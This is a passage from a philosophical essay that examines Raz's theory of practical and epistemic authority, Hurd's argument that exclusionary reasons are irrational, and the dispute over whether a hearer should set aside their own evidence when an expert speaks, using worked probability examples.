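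Kirby asks whether a subject must believe that an authority is legitimate, and finds that different parts of Raz's work support opposite answers. In 2006 Raz argued that following an authority leaves a person's self-reliance intact, because his own judgment leads him to recognise the authority. That seems to require him to believe it is legitimate. But elsewhere Raz defends the authority of governments that act on true views about what makes a life good, even over citizens who sincerely reject those views. He mentions Nazis and religious extremists as people we need a government to control, and they are unlikely to recognise its legitimacy.

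Raz replies that people of normal capacities can "in principle" understand a sound justification. Kirby asks what that could mean. Suppose the libertarian Robert Nozick was right about politics, and John Rawls, who disagreed, studied his arguments carefully and remained unconvinced. Someone might insist that Rawls could have been convinced if he had started from different beliefs. Kirby answers that, by that standard, his dog could have been convinced too, if it had been a libertarian philosopher. He concludes that Raz must give up either the claim about self-reliance or the authority of such governments over people who cannot see that that authority is legitimate.

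For experts, it seems better to require that people be able to recognise the authority. A patient who cannot tell a good doctor from a quack gets no reliable service from the good one, because he would have followed the quack just as readily. Under this requirement, however, a brilliant doctor has no authority over the patients who are least able to judge for themselves, and they may need her most.

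Quigley thinks knowability causes further trouble once authority varies from case to case. In his example, a government has sensibly restricted travel between districts during a pandemic. Someone a woman loves lives a few streets away, across a district boundary, and is seriously ill with something else and not getting proper care. The woman is no expert on pandemics, so by Raz's test she should apparently defer, but most people would think she should go. Raz could say that the law has no authority over her in this case. But to find that out, she has to deliberate about whether the law is worth obeying here, which accepting an authority was supposed to make unnecessary. Quigley proposes replacing exclusionary reasons with a habit of obedience that people can interrupt when something looks badly wrong.

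### Experts and officials

Raz thinks that theoretical authority has the same structure. In 2006 he argued that experts help people to conform to reasons for belief, just as practical authorities help them to conform to reasons for action. To get that help, the hearer has to let the expert's advice preempt his own assessment of the evidence. Suppose the resident of the damaged flats has looked at a crack in the wall and thinks it has been there for years. The engineer has examined the same crack and tells him it is new. The dependence thesis would require her to base her opinion on the evidence that bears on the question for him too, and he is more likely to reach the truth by accepting her opinion than by relying on his own. So on Raz's view he should leave his impression of the crack out of his reasoning, whereas Hurd would let him weigh it alongside what the engineer says.

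This kind of authority also depends on who is being advised. If the resident were himself a structural engineer with thirty years' experience, he might have no reason to let her opinion replace his own.

The two kinds of authority still differ, because someone can accept everything his doctor tells him without owing her obedience. The philosopher Stephen Darwall objects that knowing better does not by itself give a person the right to direct others, as does Himma (2007) in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*.

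Quigley attributes the difference to coordination. He argues that a state that could not coordinate people's behaviour would be merely a theoretical authority. Experts help people find out what they already have reason to do, but a government can also change what it makes sense for each person to do by getting everyone to act together, as with the barbecues. The arbitrator does something similar on a small scale. He is probably closer to the truth than either party, and he also gives them a single figure that both can act on.

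Quigley does not think a government gains authority just by coordinating people. A tyrant can coordinate people by punishing them harshly, and citizens can freely cooperate in their state's evil projects, but neither gives the government authority. Coordination also benefits everyone, so it cannot explain why the law binds the ordinary driver but not the car expert. He concludes that a political authority needs both coordinating power and superior knowledge. Under Raz's less demanding 1985 account, the law has authority if it knows best or can best arrange matters. McMyler's example of choosing a side of the road supports Raz, because the person in charge needed no special knowledge to choose.

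The engineer and the fire officer show what coordination adds. Even if the engineer's word settles whether the building is safe, the resident still has to decide whether going in for his medicine is worth the danger. The officer's order is supposed to settle that question too, because he has to keep all the residents outside, and each has some errand of his own.

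## Does Hurd show that obeying an authority is irrational?

The fire officer's order can settle whether the resident goes in for his medicine only if it is reasonable for the resident to let an order settle it. Hurd argues that it never is. Raz agrees that authorities ask people to be irrational if people always ought to do what the balance of their first-order reasons supports. But he thinks rationality sometimes requires people not to act on that balance, and he introduced exclusionary reasons to explain how. Hurd replies that Raz's best example doesn't contain an exclusionary reason, and that the idea is incoherent anyway.

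### The tired investor

In Raz's example, a woman called Ann has until midnight to accept a complicated investment. It may be a very good one, but she has had a long and upsetting day and doesn't trust her judgment, so she turns it down. Himma (2024) quotes the passage at length in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*. Ann says that she has a reason not to act on the merits of the case, not that the reasons against the investment outweigh the reasons for it.

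Hurd answers that tiredness is a reason for belief. It gives Ann reason to think that her conclusions about the investment may well be wrong, but no reason to ignore anything. Suppose the investment will gain her £10,000 if it is sound and lose her £20,000 if it isn't. If she had been rested when she judged it sound, she could have been 90 per cent sure, and accepting would have been worth an expected £7,000. Because she is tired, she can be only 60 per cent sure of the same conclusion, and accepting would lose her an expected £2,000, so she should decline. Her tiredness affects the decision only by lowering a probability, much as the forecaster's advice raised one for the son with the umbrella.

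Himma offers another explanation that doesn't need an exclusionary reason. He points out that considering an offer is an action, and that an exhausted person has ordinary reasons not to do it. Ann can weigh those reasons without having any reason to exclude others.

A defender of Raz could say that tired people also misjudge how tired they are. If Ann decides in the morning never to sign anything after a day like this, she may do better sticking to that rule than estimating probabilities at eleven at night. That seems right, but Hurd could treat the rule as evidence too, since it reflects what Ann thought of her late-night judgment when she was fit to assess it.

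Hurd also considers promises, using the example of a brother who promises to look after his mother so that his sister can have a holiday. The mother dislikes being alone and is frightened of having a stranger care for her, but after a few days the brother gets tired of the job and hires a companion. Many people would say that he has not taken his promise seriously, because it barred him from acting on his boredom. Hurd doesn't think the example helps Raz. It shows that people treat promises as binding in this way, but it is no clearer whether this is rational for promises than for laws. She accepts that if exclusionary reasons are incoherent, philosophers will need a new account of promising as well.

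### The nine steps

She then argues that no example could succeed. In plain words, her argument goes like this:

1. If an order bars someone from acting on the reasons against it, then in practice it bars him from considering them.
2. If he can't consider the reasons against it, then in practice he can't consider the reasons for it either, apart from the order itself.
3. So once he has received the order, it is the only reason he should consider.
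4. If the order alone makes an action rational, then any action is rational once someone orders it.
5. If an action is rational only when it meets some other requirement, then the order alone cannot justify it.
6. Some ordered actions are not rational, so the order alone does not make an action rational.
7. So an action must meet some other requirement to be rational.
8. To act rationally, then, a person must act for reasons other than the order.
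9. So it is irrational to act on an exclusionary reason.

Step 6 is hard to deny. If it were false, as Hurd says, it would be rational to stand on one's head, quit one's job or fly a kamikaze mission if ordered to. The argument depends mostly on step 1 and on the choice between steps 4 and 5.

Step 1 moves from not acting on a reason to not considering it. Raz insists that people may form their own view of any directive, as long as they don't act on it. Hurd quotes him saying so, but she also quotes passages that seem to conflict with it, such as his remark that the whole point of authorities is "to pre-empt individual judgment on the merits of a case". She thinks there is no practical difference between not acting on a reason and not considering it for the person who receives the order. If he can't act on his conclusions, thinking about the matter is pointless. It is also risky, because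 people can't choose which of their reasons will move them, and he may act on the ones he was supposed to set aside.

Neither point is enough to establish step 3. The resident could think about his medicine while he stands outside, and ask the officer to have someone fetch it. He could also decide that the order was foolish and complain the next day. Dwelling on the reasons against an order is no doubt risky for some people, but many employees still disagree with an instruction while they carry it out. If the resident can do that, he may consider many things besides the order.

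The choice between steps 4 and 5 resembles the old theological question of whether God's commands make actions right or God commands actions that were already right. Hurd thinks human commands leave the same two options. Either the order itself makes the action rational, in which case any order would make the action it commands rational, or something else does, in which case the order makes no difference to whether the action is rational.

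But an order can matter without being the whole explanation. The owner of the leaky roof pays £5,000 because the arbitrator awarded £5,000. If a passer-by had named that figure, she would have had no reason to pay it. The arbitrator's award counts because he is more likely than she is to work out what she owes. Raz can therefore agree with Hurd that something besides the award makes it rational to pay, and still deny step 8, which says that this must be the owner's reason for paying. Hurd is aware of this reply, and most of her argument is meant to block it.

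### Legitimacy and jurisdiction

On Raz's view, it is rational to follow only a legitimate authority that stays within its jurisdiction, which rules out obeying most of the absurd orders. People would then reason in two stages. They would first weigh ordinary reasons to find out whether an authority is legitimate and is acting within its jurisdiction. If it is, they would follow its directives without weighing those reasons again, because they will do better that way in the long run.

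Hurd replies that nobody can complete the first stage. An authority is legitimate only if its directives fit the reasons better than people's own decisions would. To find that out, she says, a person has to work out in each case what the reasons support and compare his answer with the authority's. But exclusionary reasons rule this out, so he cannot obey the authority and also do the checking that would make his obedience rational.

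Hurd makes the same argument about jurisdiction, but it is less convincing there. She assumes that an authority exceeds its jurisdiction whenever it fails to base a directive on the reasons that already applied to people. On that assumption, checking an authority's jurisdiction requires weighing those reasons. But jurisdiction is usually simpler to check. A driver doesn't need to judge what he should eat to know that a traffic warden has no authority over it.

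Raz had hoped to limit this checking by distinguishing great mistakes from clear ones, which people can spot without redoing the work. Hurd tests the distinction on a calculator that goes wrong only on long sums with large figures. It might never make a clear mistake, yet be consistently wrong on long sums without anyone noticing. Nobody would think it rational to judge its accuracy on hard sums by its accuracy on easy ones. A government could likewise avoid obvious blunders while its laws regularly departed from what people had reason to do. Hurd concludes that people can discover such errors only by recalculating the sums, or weighing the reasons for the laws, themselves. She adds that a trial period would not be enough, because people need to keep checking for as long as the authority claims to be legitimate.

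### Exceptions, scope and force

The remaining replies try to show that people who accept an order still have plenty to think about. One is that orders have unstated exceptions. A mother who tells her child to stay at the table doesn't mean him to stay there if the kitchen catches fire. Hurd answers that if orders had an exception whenever the balance of reasons went against them, they would never change what anyone should do, and that if only some of those cases are exceptions, people have to weigh all the reasons to find out which ones.

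The second half of that answer is too quick. Hatzistavrou, in *The deliberative and epistemic dimension of legitimate authoritative directives*, imagines a general who orders a colonel to take his regiment to the nearby forest for training every Thursday. The colonel may ask whether a forecast of a severe storm defeats the order this week, or whether the order still applies once a fire has destroyed the forest. If the order were to go just once a month, he could choose the day. Hatzistavrou points out that the colonel would not be weighing the general's command in any of these cases, though he might consider some reasons against it.

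Vague rules are more of a problem for Raz. Ehrenberg discusses someone who wants to ride a Segway in a park where a sign prohibits vehicles. He thinks that if no official has decided whether a Segway is a vehicle, the rider has to look at the reasons behind the rule, which are the reasons the rule was supposed to save him from weighing. So Hurd's rejoinder works quite well for a rule like this one, but not for the general's order.

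Another reply is that an order excludes only some reasons. When the mother orders her son to take an umbrella, she may exclude his embarrassment and his wish to get wet, but not the fact that the umbrella is broken or belongs to someone else. Hurd points out that the order doesn't specify which reasons it excludes, so she thinks the son would have to find out which reasons he does better by ignoring. He would have to compare all the occasions when he considered his embarrassment with all those when he ignored it, and do so again every time his mother gave an order.

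Raz intended an easier test, on which an order excludes the reasons that the authority was meant to consider when giving it. The mother knows that umbrellas embarrass her son, but she may not know that this one is broken. Ehrenberg worries that even this test would have people constantly checking whether the authority should have considered each reason, and assessing the reason's merits in the process. He infers that orders must exclude reasons by broad kinds. If so, the son only has to recognise embarrassment as the kind of thing his mother has already taken into account.

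In the final reply, the legal philosopher Stephen Perry proposed that an order makes contrary reasons weigh less without excluding them. Hurd asks why carrying the umbrella would be only 2 points bad after the mother spoke if it was 4 points bad before. If the son knew that he always exaggerated his dislike of umbrellas, he might have a good reason to discount it, but he would have that reason whether or not his mother gave an order.

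### Checking without repeating the work

Hurd's case against Raz depends heavily on her claim that people can establish an authority's legitimacy only by weighing the reasons in every case. Her own example of a calculator suggests that this is wrong. She is right that easy sums are a poor test of how it handles hard ones, but its owner could test it on hard ones. If it gets one long sum in twenty wrong, someone who checks sixty long sums at random has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. He could also compare it with another machine, or see whether his accounts agree with the bank's. It might develop a fault later, so he should keep checking, but he could do this once a month rather than every time he uses it. Hurd goes from saying that the comparison must last as long as the authority does to saying that it must cover every decision.

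The checks don't have to interfere with obedience either. A clerk can enter the calculator's total today and repeat the sum next week, or leave that to an auditor. People can also observe the results of many authorities' work without repeating it. Someone who knows no engineering can find out how often buildings collapse under different regulations.

These methods have limits, which matter more for law than for arithmetic. If a building has stood for several years, people still know little about how it will withstand an earthquake that comes once a century. An auditor also needs to know what counts as a good result. He can count deaths before and after a government lowers a speed limit, but he has to decide how much weight to give to longer journeys. People who disagree about that may disagree about the audit too.

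Hurd also argues, in a footnote, that whenever someone obeys a mistaken law, he reduces by one the number of times he acts rationally in the long run. Suppose a government gives 100 directives on yes-or-no questions and is right on 90 of them, while a citizen relying on his own judgment would be right on 75. If he always obeys, he makes ten mistakes, all of which Hurd counts against him, but he would make 25 if he relied on himself. To get more than 90 right, he would have to be able to tell at least some of the government's mistakes from his own.

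Hurd also changes her standard here. She began by saying that rational people act on the balance of reasons available to them. But the reasons that make those ten directives mistaken may not be available to the citizen. If so, obeying them was unlucky but not irrational.

Hurd's account of advice creates a further difficulty. She believes that people can identify a theoretical authority by its motives and resources, without judging the merits of what it recommends. If a citizen can tell in this way that a legislature is a better judge than he is, he has also gone a long way towards showing that it passes Raz's test, which is about who will get closer to the right answer. Hurd can't very well hold that credentials are enough to show that a legislature's advice should be trusted, but that only a case-by-case comparison can show that it should be obeyed. She also accepts a rule of thumb that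 people should stop considering further evidence once what they have is good enough compared with what they might still collect, so she agrees that it is sometimes rational to stop deliberating.

The best answer on Hurd's behalf is that credentials show only how far to believe someone, and Raz needs them to show more. If the resident treats the engineer's word as evidence, he can keep considering everything else he learns, and strong enough contrary evidence would change his mind. Raz, however, wants people to set certain reasons aside even when they can see them plainly. An authority's generally good record may not justify that in an unusual case. For example, Quigley's woman, whose loved one is ill across the district boundary, can learn very little from the government's record on travel restrictions about what to do in her situation.

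Raz could reply that people should look at how past disagreements turned out. If the citizen and the government make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in about 30 of the 100 cases, and the government will be right in about three quarters of those. Unless something distinguishes the present case from those, the citizen should expect the government to be right this time too.

Hurd can accept all of that. The citizen has evidence that the directive is probably correct, so he follows it, and the directive outweighs his own opinion without excluding anything. But if she accepts this, she can't say that he is irrational to obey without working through the merits. Her dilemma shows that it would be irrational to do something merely because someone, no matter who, had ordered it, but not that it is irrational to follow an authority with a good record. Her remaining objection to Raz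 is that exclusionary reasons aren't needed to explain why people should follow such an authority, because evidence can explain it.

### What do exclusionary reasons exclude?

Himma defends a view of that kind. He thinks exclusionary reasons are coherent and that using them need not be irrational, but that they do nothing in people's reasoning that ordinary reasons couldn't do. A soldier ordered to take a tradesman's van can treat the order as a very weighty reason that only something like gross injustice would outweigh. He will usually do the same thing as he would if he treated the order as exclusionary, except where many small reasons add up, as with the laptop, the passport and the cat in the damaged flats. Anyone who thinks that no number of minor inconveniences should justify disobedience will want to treat orders as more than very weighty reasons.

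Other critics disagree with Raz on different grounds. Himma mentions Daniel Whiting, who argues that people can't choose which reasons they act for, and Noam Gur, who accepts the concept of exclusionary reasons but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* argues that an attractive account of moral motivation conflicts with the idea that anything could exclude a moral reason, so exclusionary reasons have at most a narrow role.

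Some of the dispute comes from confusion about what the term means. Moore (2023) distinguishes three senses in *Requiem for a Concept*, and the soldier's order illustrates each. In the motivational sense, which was Raz's, the soldier should not be moved by the tradesman's inconvenience, though it still counts against taking the van. In the justificatory sense, the inconvenience no longer bears on whether taking the van is right. In the heuristic sense, the soldier should not think about the inconvenience, or should stop thinking about it.

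Step 1 of Hurd's argument moves from the motivational sense to the heuristic one. Hatzistavrou (2012), in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*, notes that some critics think Raz was committed to both senses. In his other paper, Hatzistavrou illustrates how much the two senses differ with the example of the Spartans whom Leonidas ordered to hold Thermopylae. One soldier might imagine running away without being tempted to. Another might throw down his shield on a sudden urge, without considering anything first.

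Hatzistavrou thinks legitimate orders exclude one kind of thinking, which is weighing whether the order is right while being willing to act on one's own answer. A Spartan who felt free to do that would not have accepted Leonidas as his leader. A Spartan who did accept him may still go over the arguments as an idle exercise, and may sometimes be justified in challenging the order, because Hatzistavrou thinks not reconsidering is only the default. This view supports part of Hurd's step 1, since an order restricts deliberation as well as motives, but it doesn't support step 3, because people may still consider many things besides the order.

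Moore thinks philosophers should give up exclusionary reasons for commands and laws in all three senses. He rejects the motivational sense because, he says, officers and lawmakers want people to do certain things and seldom care why. He admits that the justificatory sense is closer to how people ordinarily think about orders, and that Raz's worry about double counting requires it, since only someone adding up the reasons for and against an action could count one of them twice. But he denies that orders stop other reasons from counting, because he thinks valid reasons always count for something. Heuer's *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (2023) examines whether exclusionary reasons can explain how moral duties differ from ordinary reasons. Moore reports that Heuer objected to the justificatory sense because it would require something good to stop being good, which she found impossible and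 undesirable.

Raz himself gave Moore a comparison for moral rules that only extreme consequences can override. Someone standing in front of a dam doesn't see the water rising behind it until it spills over the top, but the water at the bottom has added as much to the height as the water that spills over. Moore takes the same view of orders, so he thinks the tradesman's inconvenience counts even when the soldier is right to take the van, though people may not notice it until much more is at stake.

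Adams's *In defense of exclusionary reasons* also rejects Raz's motivational account but keeps the concept, basing it on how reasons justify actions. Adams contrasts exclusion with undercutting, in which a new fact destroys the support that a reason seemed to give. For example, a wall's looking red is usually a reason to believe that it is red, but not once someone notices a red lamp shining on it. On Hurd's account, Ann's tiredness similarly weakens the support that her calculations give to her conclusion. An exclusionary reason would have to work differently, since the soldier has no reason to doubt that losing the van is a nuisance.

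Ehrenberg keeps exclusionary reasons too, but denies that the law claims to provide them. Many legal systems have a defence of necessity. In Illinois, someone could break the law if he reasonably believed he had to do so to avoid a greater injury and was not to blame for the situation. A passer-by who takes a fire extinguisher from a shop to save a person trapped in the building next door might use this defence. Ehrenberg argues that the law can hardly tell people never to act on their own reasons if it will excuse them when those reasons turn out to be good enough. Raz answered that such defences are exceptions that the law itself defines. Ehrenberg replies that the first person to use a new defence has to act on his own judgment, because no court has yet recognised it.

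He also discusses a Vermont case from 1979 about protesters who trespassed at a nuclear power plant. One judge thought they could not plead necessity at all, because the legislature had already weighed the risks of nuclear power and decided in its favour. The judge's position is very close to Raz's view. The majority rejected the protesters' defence but was willing to consider it, which Ehrenberg takes to mean that the law had not excluded even the reasons the legislature had considered.

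His reading makes the law less demanding, but it doesn't answer Hurd. She would still ask why it is rational for people to let the law replace their contrary reasons, whether or not the law claims to do so.

Moore does find a use for exclusionary reasons, in the heuristic sense, in cases of expert advice and people's own past decisions. Advice begins as a reason for belief, as Hurd says. But once someone has good grounds to think that an expert's conclusion is better than any he would reach himself, he also has a reason not to keep reopening the question. Moore counts this as a reason for action, because reconsidering is something people do. Raz objected that there is nothing wrong with going through the arguments again for amusement. Moore replies that the advice gives people a reason to avoid serious reconsideration, in which they might still change their minds.

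Raz himself may have changed his position later. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), he wrote that the advice of a friend who knows the stock market well is an exclusionary reason. Moore reports that Raz seems to have changed his mind about this by 2010. In an unpublished paper from 2021, Raz defined exclusionary reasons as he always had, but chose to "remain non-committal" about whether they best explain how an authority's directive preempts a person's other reasons.

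## Should a hearer set aside their own evidence when an expert speaks?

Suppose the resident of the damaged flats sees dust in the crack in his wall and so thinks the crack is old. The engineer then tells him it is new. Raz would have him disregard the dust, while Hurd would let him weigh it against the engineer's opinion.

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief, have a very similar dispute. They use the term "epistemic authority" for a source better placed than the hearer to know about some subject. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that an epistemic authority's belief works much as Raz thinks a directive does. On her view, the authority's belief gives the hearer a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason "replaces my other reasons" rather than simply being added to them (quoted in McMyler, *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, 2014). Her opponents hold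 the total evidence view, on which the hearer should weigh the expert's word with everything else he knows.

Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* that, on Zagzebski's view, the resident keeps his old reasons, including the dust, but stops using them to settle the question. Zagzebski's kind of preemption is broader than Raz's, which excludes only reasons against doing what the authority says. Her hearer sets aside his evidence on both sides, including any that supports the expert.

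### The track record

Zagzebski's main argument comes from Raz. Raz imagines someone who always makes up his own mind first and then, when he disagrees with an authority, gives its answer some extra weight. When the extra weight doesn't change his mind, he is relying on the worse judge of the two, so Raz concludes that he would do best to adopt the authority's answer every time.

Suppose the engineer is right about 90 per cent of cracks and the resident about 70 per cent, and that they make their mistakes independently. In 100 cases they would do as follows:

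| | Engineer right | Engineer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resident right | 63 | 7 |
| Resident wrong | 27 | 3 |

They disagree in 34 cases, and the engineer is right in 27 of those, or 79 per cent. If the resident always accepts her answer, he is right 90 times. If he sides with himself in half of the disagreements, without knowing which half to choose, he avoids three or four of her mistakes but makes thirteen or fourteen of his own, and his accuracy falls to 80 per cent.

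Zagzebski compares following an expert to guessing which of two lights will flash, a task given to people and rats in experiments. If the green light flashes 75 per cent of the time, people tend to guess green about 75 per cent of the time, which would make them right only 62.5 per cent of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75 per cent of the time. Zagzebski thinks people should likewise follow an expert "all of the time".

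Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, applies the argument to degrees of confidence. Suppose an expert is 78 per cent confident of something. A hearer who also counts his own reasons for doubting it will end up less confident than the expert, even though the expert is by hypothesis more likely to settle on the right figure.

Arnon Keren appeals to trust to defend preemption, the view that hearers should set aside their own evidence when an expert speaks. As Jäger (2022) describes the argument in *Epistemic Authority*, trusting someone involves lowering one's guard, and a hearer who still weighs his own evidence in case the speaker is wrong has not lowered it. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so people can lower their guard without dropping it completely. Keren's argument also leaves open when it is reasonable to trust a speaker that much.

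Constantin and Grundmann, in *Epistemic Authority*, argue that an authority's belief undercuts the hearer's evidence, as the red lamp undercut the evidence that the wall was red. When the resident learns what the engineer thinks, he gains reason to believe that she has assessed his evidence better than he did, so he no longer has good grounds for thinking the dust shows that the crack is old. This seems a better argument than the one from track records, because it explains why his evidence stops counting. The argument works only if the engineer has taken the dust into account, and Constantin and Grundmann accept a condition of this kind. Leonard (2025), in *Authoritative Testimony, Preemptive Reasons, and Opinionated Apprentices*, illustrates the condition with a botanist who identifies a plant as poison ivy. If the hearer knows that it is a different plant painted to look like poison ivy,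 and that the botanist doesn't know this, he shouldn't treat her as an authority on that plant.

### Doing better than always deferring

Lackey points out that the track-record argument is about which answer to accept, and that a hearer could accept the expert's answer every time without setting his own evidence aside, by weighing it against hers and finding hers stronger each time. The resident's impression is right 70 per cent of the time and the engineer is right 90 per cent of the time, so if he weighs them properly he will side with her in all 34 disagreements and be right 90 times, the same as if he had ignored his impression.

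If he weighs his own impression, he will also have a better idea of how confident to be. When he and the engineer agree, they are right in 63 cases out of 66, or 95 per cent. When they disagree, she is right in 79 per cent of cases. If he discards his impression, he will be 90 per cent confident in every case, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree. If a mistake would be serious enough, he might want a second inspection whenever the engineer had more than a 15 per cent chance of being wrong. By weighing his impression, he would know to ask for one when they disagreed.

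Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy about cases of agreement. If a person has a good reason of his own for a belief, that reason and the authority's agreement together can make the belief more probable than the agreement alone would. Preemption has the odd result that someone who already believes the right thing for good reasons has to stop relying on those reasons as soon as an expert tells him he is right.

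A hearer can become more accurate than the expert if he knows when to rely on himself. Suppose that in 5 per cent of cases the resident can tell that he is unusually well placed to judge, perhaps because he remembers the crack appearing, and that he is right in 99 per cent of those cases. If he trusts himself then and the engineer the rest of the time, his accuracy rises from 90 per cent to about 90.5 per cent. Lackey suggests several policies of this kind, such as following an authority except when the hearer is certain that she is wrong.

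The gain is small, and he could easily lose it. If the resident were right in only 80 per cent of the cases he picked out, his overall accuracy would fall to 89.5 per cent, and he would do better to defer every time. He has to be more reliable than the engineer in those cases, and feeling certain doesn't guarantee that. Lackey also suggests an exception for cases where one *knows* the authority is wrong. That policy could never fail, but people often think they know things when they don't. Raz's argument still holds in a narrower form, because he assumed that "there is no other relevant information available", though outside arithmetical examples people often do have some.

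Popowicz contrasts two people who consult an expert. One asks the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles, a subject on which the asker's observations of everyday objects are unlikely to help. The other is a patient, who knows things about his symptoms that his doctor can learn only by asking. Jäger describes a harder case from the philosopher Józef Bocheński's days as a trainee pilot. Bocheński had carefully worked out a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the journey by heart, called it nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without giving a reason. Bocheński was probably right to obey, since the instructor would have known about most of the factors in such a calculation. But if Bocheński had seen a storm warning that the instructor had missed, it would have been foolish to ignore it.

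Constantin and Grundmann discuss a case in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson who looks up on a clear evening can't see it. They accept that she may rely on her eyes, but only because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, which takes the question outside his authority. Jäger objects that the astronomer would then lose his authority over the question even if she did see the comet, which seems strange because his prediction would have been right. That is perhaps less strange than he suggests, since people who can feel the rain don't need a forecaster to tell them it is raining. The greater difficulty is that the layperson has to compare her evidence with the astronomer's to find out whether he is still an authority, which means she is already weighing the two.

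### Outrageous advice and corrupt communities

Zagzebski considers a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She says the patient will trust his belief that nobody should take that many pills more than his belief that the doctor is a good guide to his health, so he can stop treating the doctor as an authority. Lackey asks how the advice could strike him as outrageous if he has set aside everything he knows about pills. Preemption seems to deprive him of the evidence he needs to reject the advice.

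Grundmann (2021), in *Preemptive Authority*, replies that sounding outrageous is not alone a reason to reject what an expert says, because some outrageous claims are true. He thinks laypeople should not use their own reasons about the expert's subject, but can use other kinds. Jäger lists three of these: other experts may disagree, the expert may have contradicted herself, or her claim may conflict with what is known in another field. This is good advice about physics, where many true claims sound absurd to people who haven't studied it. It even works for the pills, since the patient can use arithmetic to see that 4,000 an hour is more than one a second and would leave him no time to sleep, but it would help less if the doctor had told him to take 40 a day.

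Lackey's most serious objection concerns people who grow up in corrupt communities. On one of Zagzebski's tests, a person should treat someone as an authority if he conscientiously judges that believing what she believes makes him more likely to form a belief that will survive his own careful reflection. Someone who grows up among white supremacists may well judge this of the group's leaders, because its teachings have shaped how he reflects. The more isolated the group, the more easily its leaders pass the test. Preemption would then make it rational for him to accept their racism and disregard any evidence against it.

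Jäger answers that this happens only if a person can become an authority merely because the hearer thinks she is one. On his own account, she must be in a better position to know, so racist leaders don't qualify. He admits that this doesn't help people who choose the wrong authorities, and they are the people Lackey worries about.

Weighing the evidence may not help them much at first either. If nearly everything a young man has heard comes from members of the group, his total evidence may support what they say. But when he later meets people who contradict the group, on the total evidence view what they tell him can count as evidence, and over time it may change his mind. Lackey adds that a person who defers completely has no need to collect evidence or listen to opposing views, so if he ever stops trusting the authority, he will have little else to go on.

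### The expert as adviser

Lackey proposes that people should always treat experts as advisers, however good the experts are. She compares them to expert witnesses in court. Nobody tells jurors to let a witness's opinion replace the rest of the evidence, and doing so would leave the jury little to decide. Often each side calls its own expert, and the jurors have to weigh both opinions.

An adviser also has to be able to explain her opinion. In one of Lackey's examples, Matilda, an oncologist, is away when a patient's scans arrive. A very competent colleague reads them and has time to tell her only that the patient has pancreatic cancer. Matilda now knows the diagnosis, but Lackey thinks she shouldn't announce it to the patient as his specialist, because she couldn't answer his questions about it. If expertise were only about telling people the truth, there would be nothing wrong with announcing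 it.

This emphasis on explanation is supposed to help people choose between experts who disagree. Even a layperson who can't tell which of them is right may be able to tell which is clearer, more open-minded or a better listener. But those qualities are only loosely connected with being right. A homeopath with an hour for each appointment may explain things more patiently than a surgeon with ten minutes. Lackey also requires an expert to be reliable, but the patient can't see whether an expert meets that requirement.

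Lackey argues that people who know nothing about a subject can still treat an expert as a mere adviser. In her example, someone asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue with no idea how to assess the answer. He can still have evidence about the scientist, such as her training and record, and it may be strong enough to settle the matter. That seems right, but he would believe the same thing whether he treated her as an adviser or as an authority, since he has no evidence of his own about gunshot residue to set aside.

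Jäger thinks preemption also neglects understanding. When a pupil makes a mistake, a good teacher usually wants him to see which of his reasons were good and where he went wrong, not just to copy down the correct answer. He can't see this if he sets his reasons aside.

### Does advice sum up the evidence?

In 1991 Hurd had to consider whether advice preempts other evidence, that is, whether it bars people from considering that evidence. If it did, her objection to orders would apply to theoretical authority too. She rewrote her nine-step argument against commands as an argument against advice, then rejected its first step because people normally expect a hearer to consider advice along with everything else.

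Hurd examines four ways in which advice might nonetheless exclude other evidence:

- *People have to take advice or leave it.* Advice is someone's judgment about the evidence, so it might seem impossible to weigh it as one more piece. Hurd replies that a reliable person's judgment is itself evidence. Someone can consider both the forecast and the look of the moon, even if the forecaster looked at the moon too.
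- *Advice sums up the other evidence.* If so, a hearer who adds it to that evidence counts the same thing twice.
- *All evidence excludes further evidence, because people have to stop deliberating at some point.* Hurd accepts this, but if it were a problem, it would be a problem for every belief and not just for those that come from advice.
- *Some advice is so good, and the hearer so ignorant, that there is nothing left to consider.* A doctor might tell a patient that only a certain diet will save his life. Hurd says that any sufficiently strong evidence has this effect. Seeing a bumblebee fly, for instance, settles whether bumblebees can fly.

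The worry about double-counting is the most serious of these. Hurd takes it from the legal philosopher Donald Regan, who described laws as "indicator rules" that show where the balance of other reasons lies. She applies the idea to a lawyer who tells a client that two witnesses should sign her will. If the client has already reached the same conclusion from law books, friends or television programmes, and then adds the lawyer's advice as a further reason, she may become more confident than she should be, because the lawyer was relying on the same law.

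Hurd argues that people can add advice to their other evidence, including the evidence that led to the advice. The argument starts from a distinction between signs and signals. Storm clouds are a sign of snow, because they are causally connected with it. A forecast of snow is a signal, because someone uses it to communicate a judgment. People can combine a signal with the signs it sums up, just as they combine other summaries with what they summarize. A thermometer sums up how cold the day is, as does the ice on a lake, and the cold in turn sums up the atmospheric conditions that caused it. If nobody could combine a summary with what it sums up, nobody could consider all these things together. Hurd concludes that advice, like a thermometer reading, is causally connected with the facts.

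The difference between signs, such as clouds, and signals, such as forecasts, doesn't matter, but that doesn't mean people can give advice its full weight on top of their other evidence. Someone who has seen the clouds and then hears the forecast should ask whether the forecaster had already allowed for those clouds. If she had, the clouds add little to the evidence he gets from her forecast.

Bayes's rule, which is the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In the resident's case, it says:

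odds that the crack is new = odds beforehand × *E* × *R*

- *E* is the chance that the engineer would say "new" if the crack were new, divided by the chance that she would say so if it were old.
- *R* is the chance that the resident would have the impression he has if the crack were new and the engineer had said so, divided by the chance that he would have it if the crack were old and she had still said it was new.

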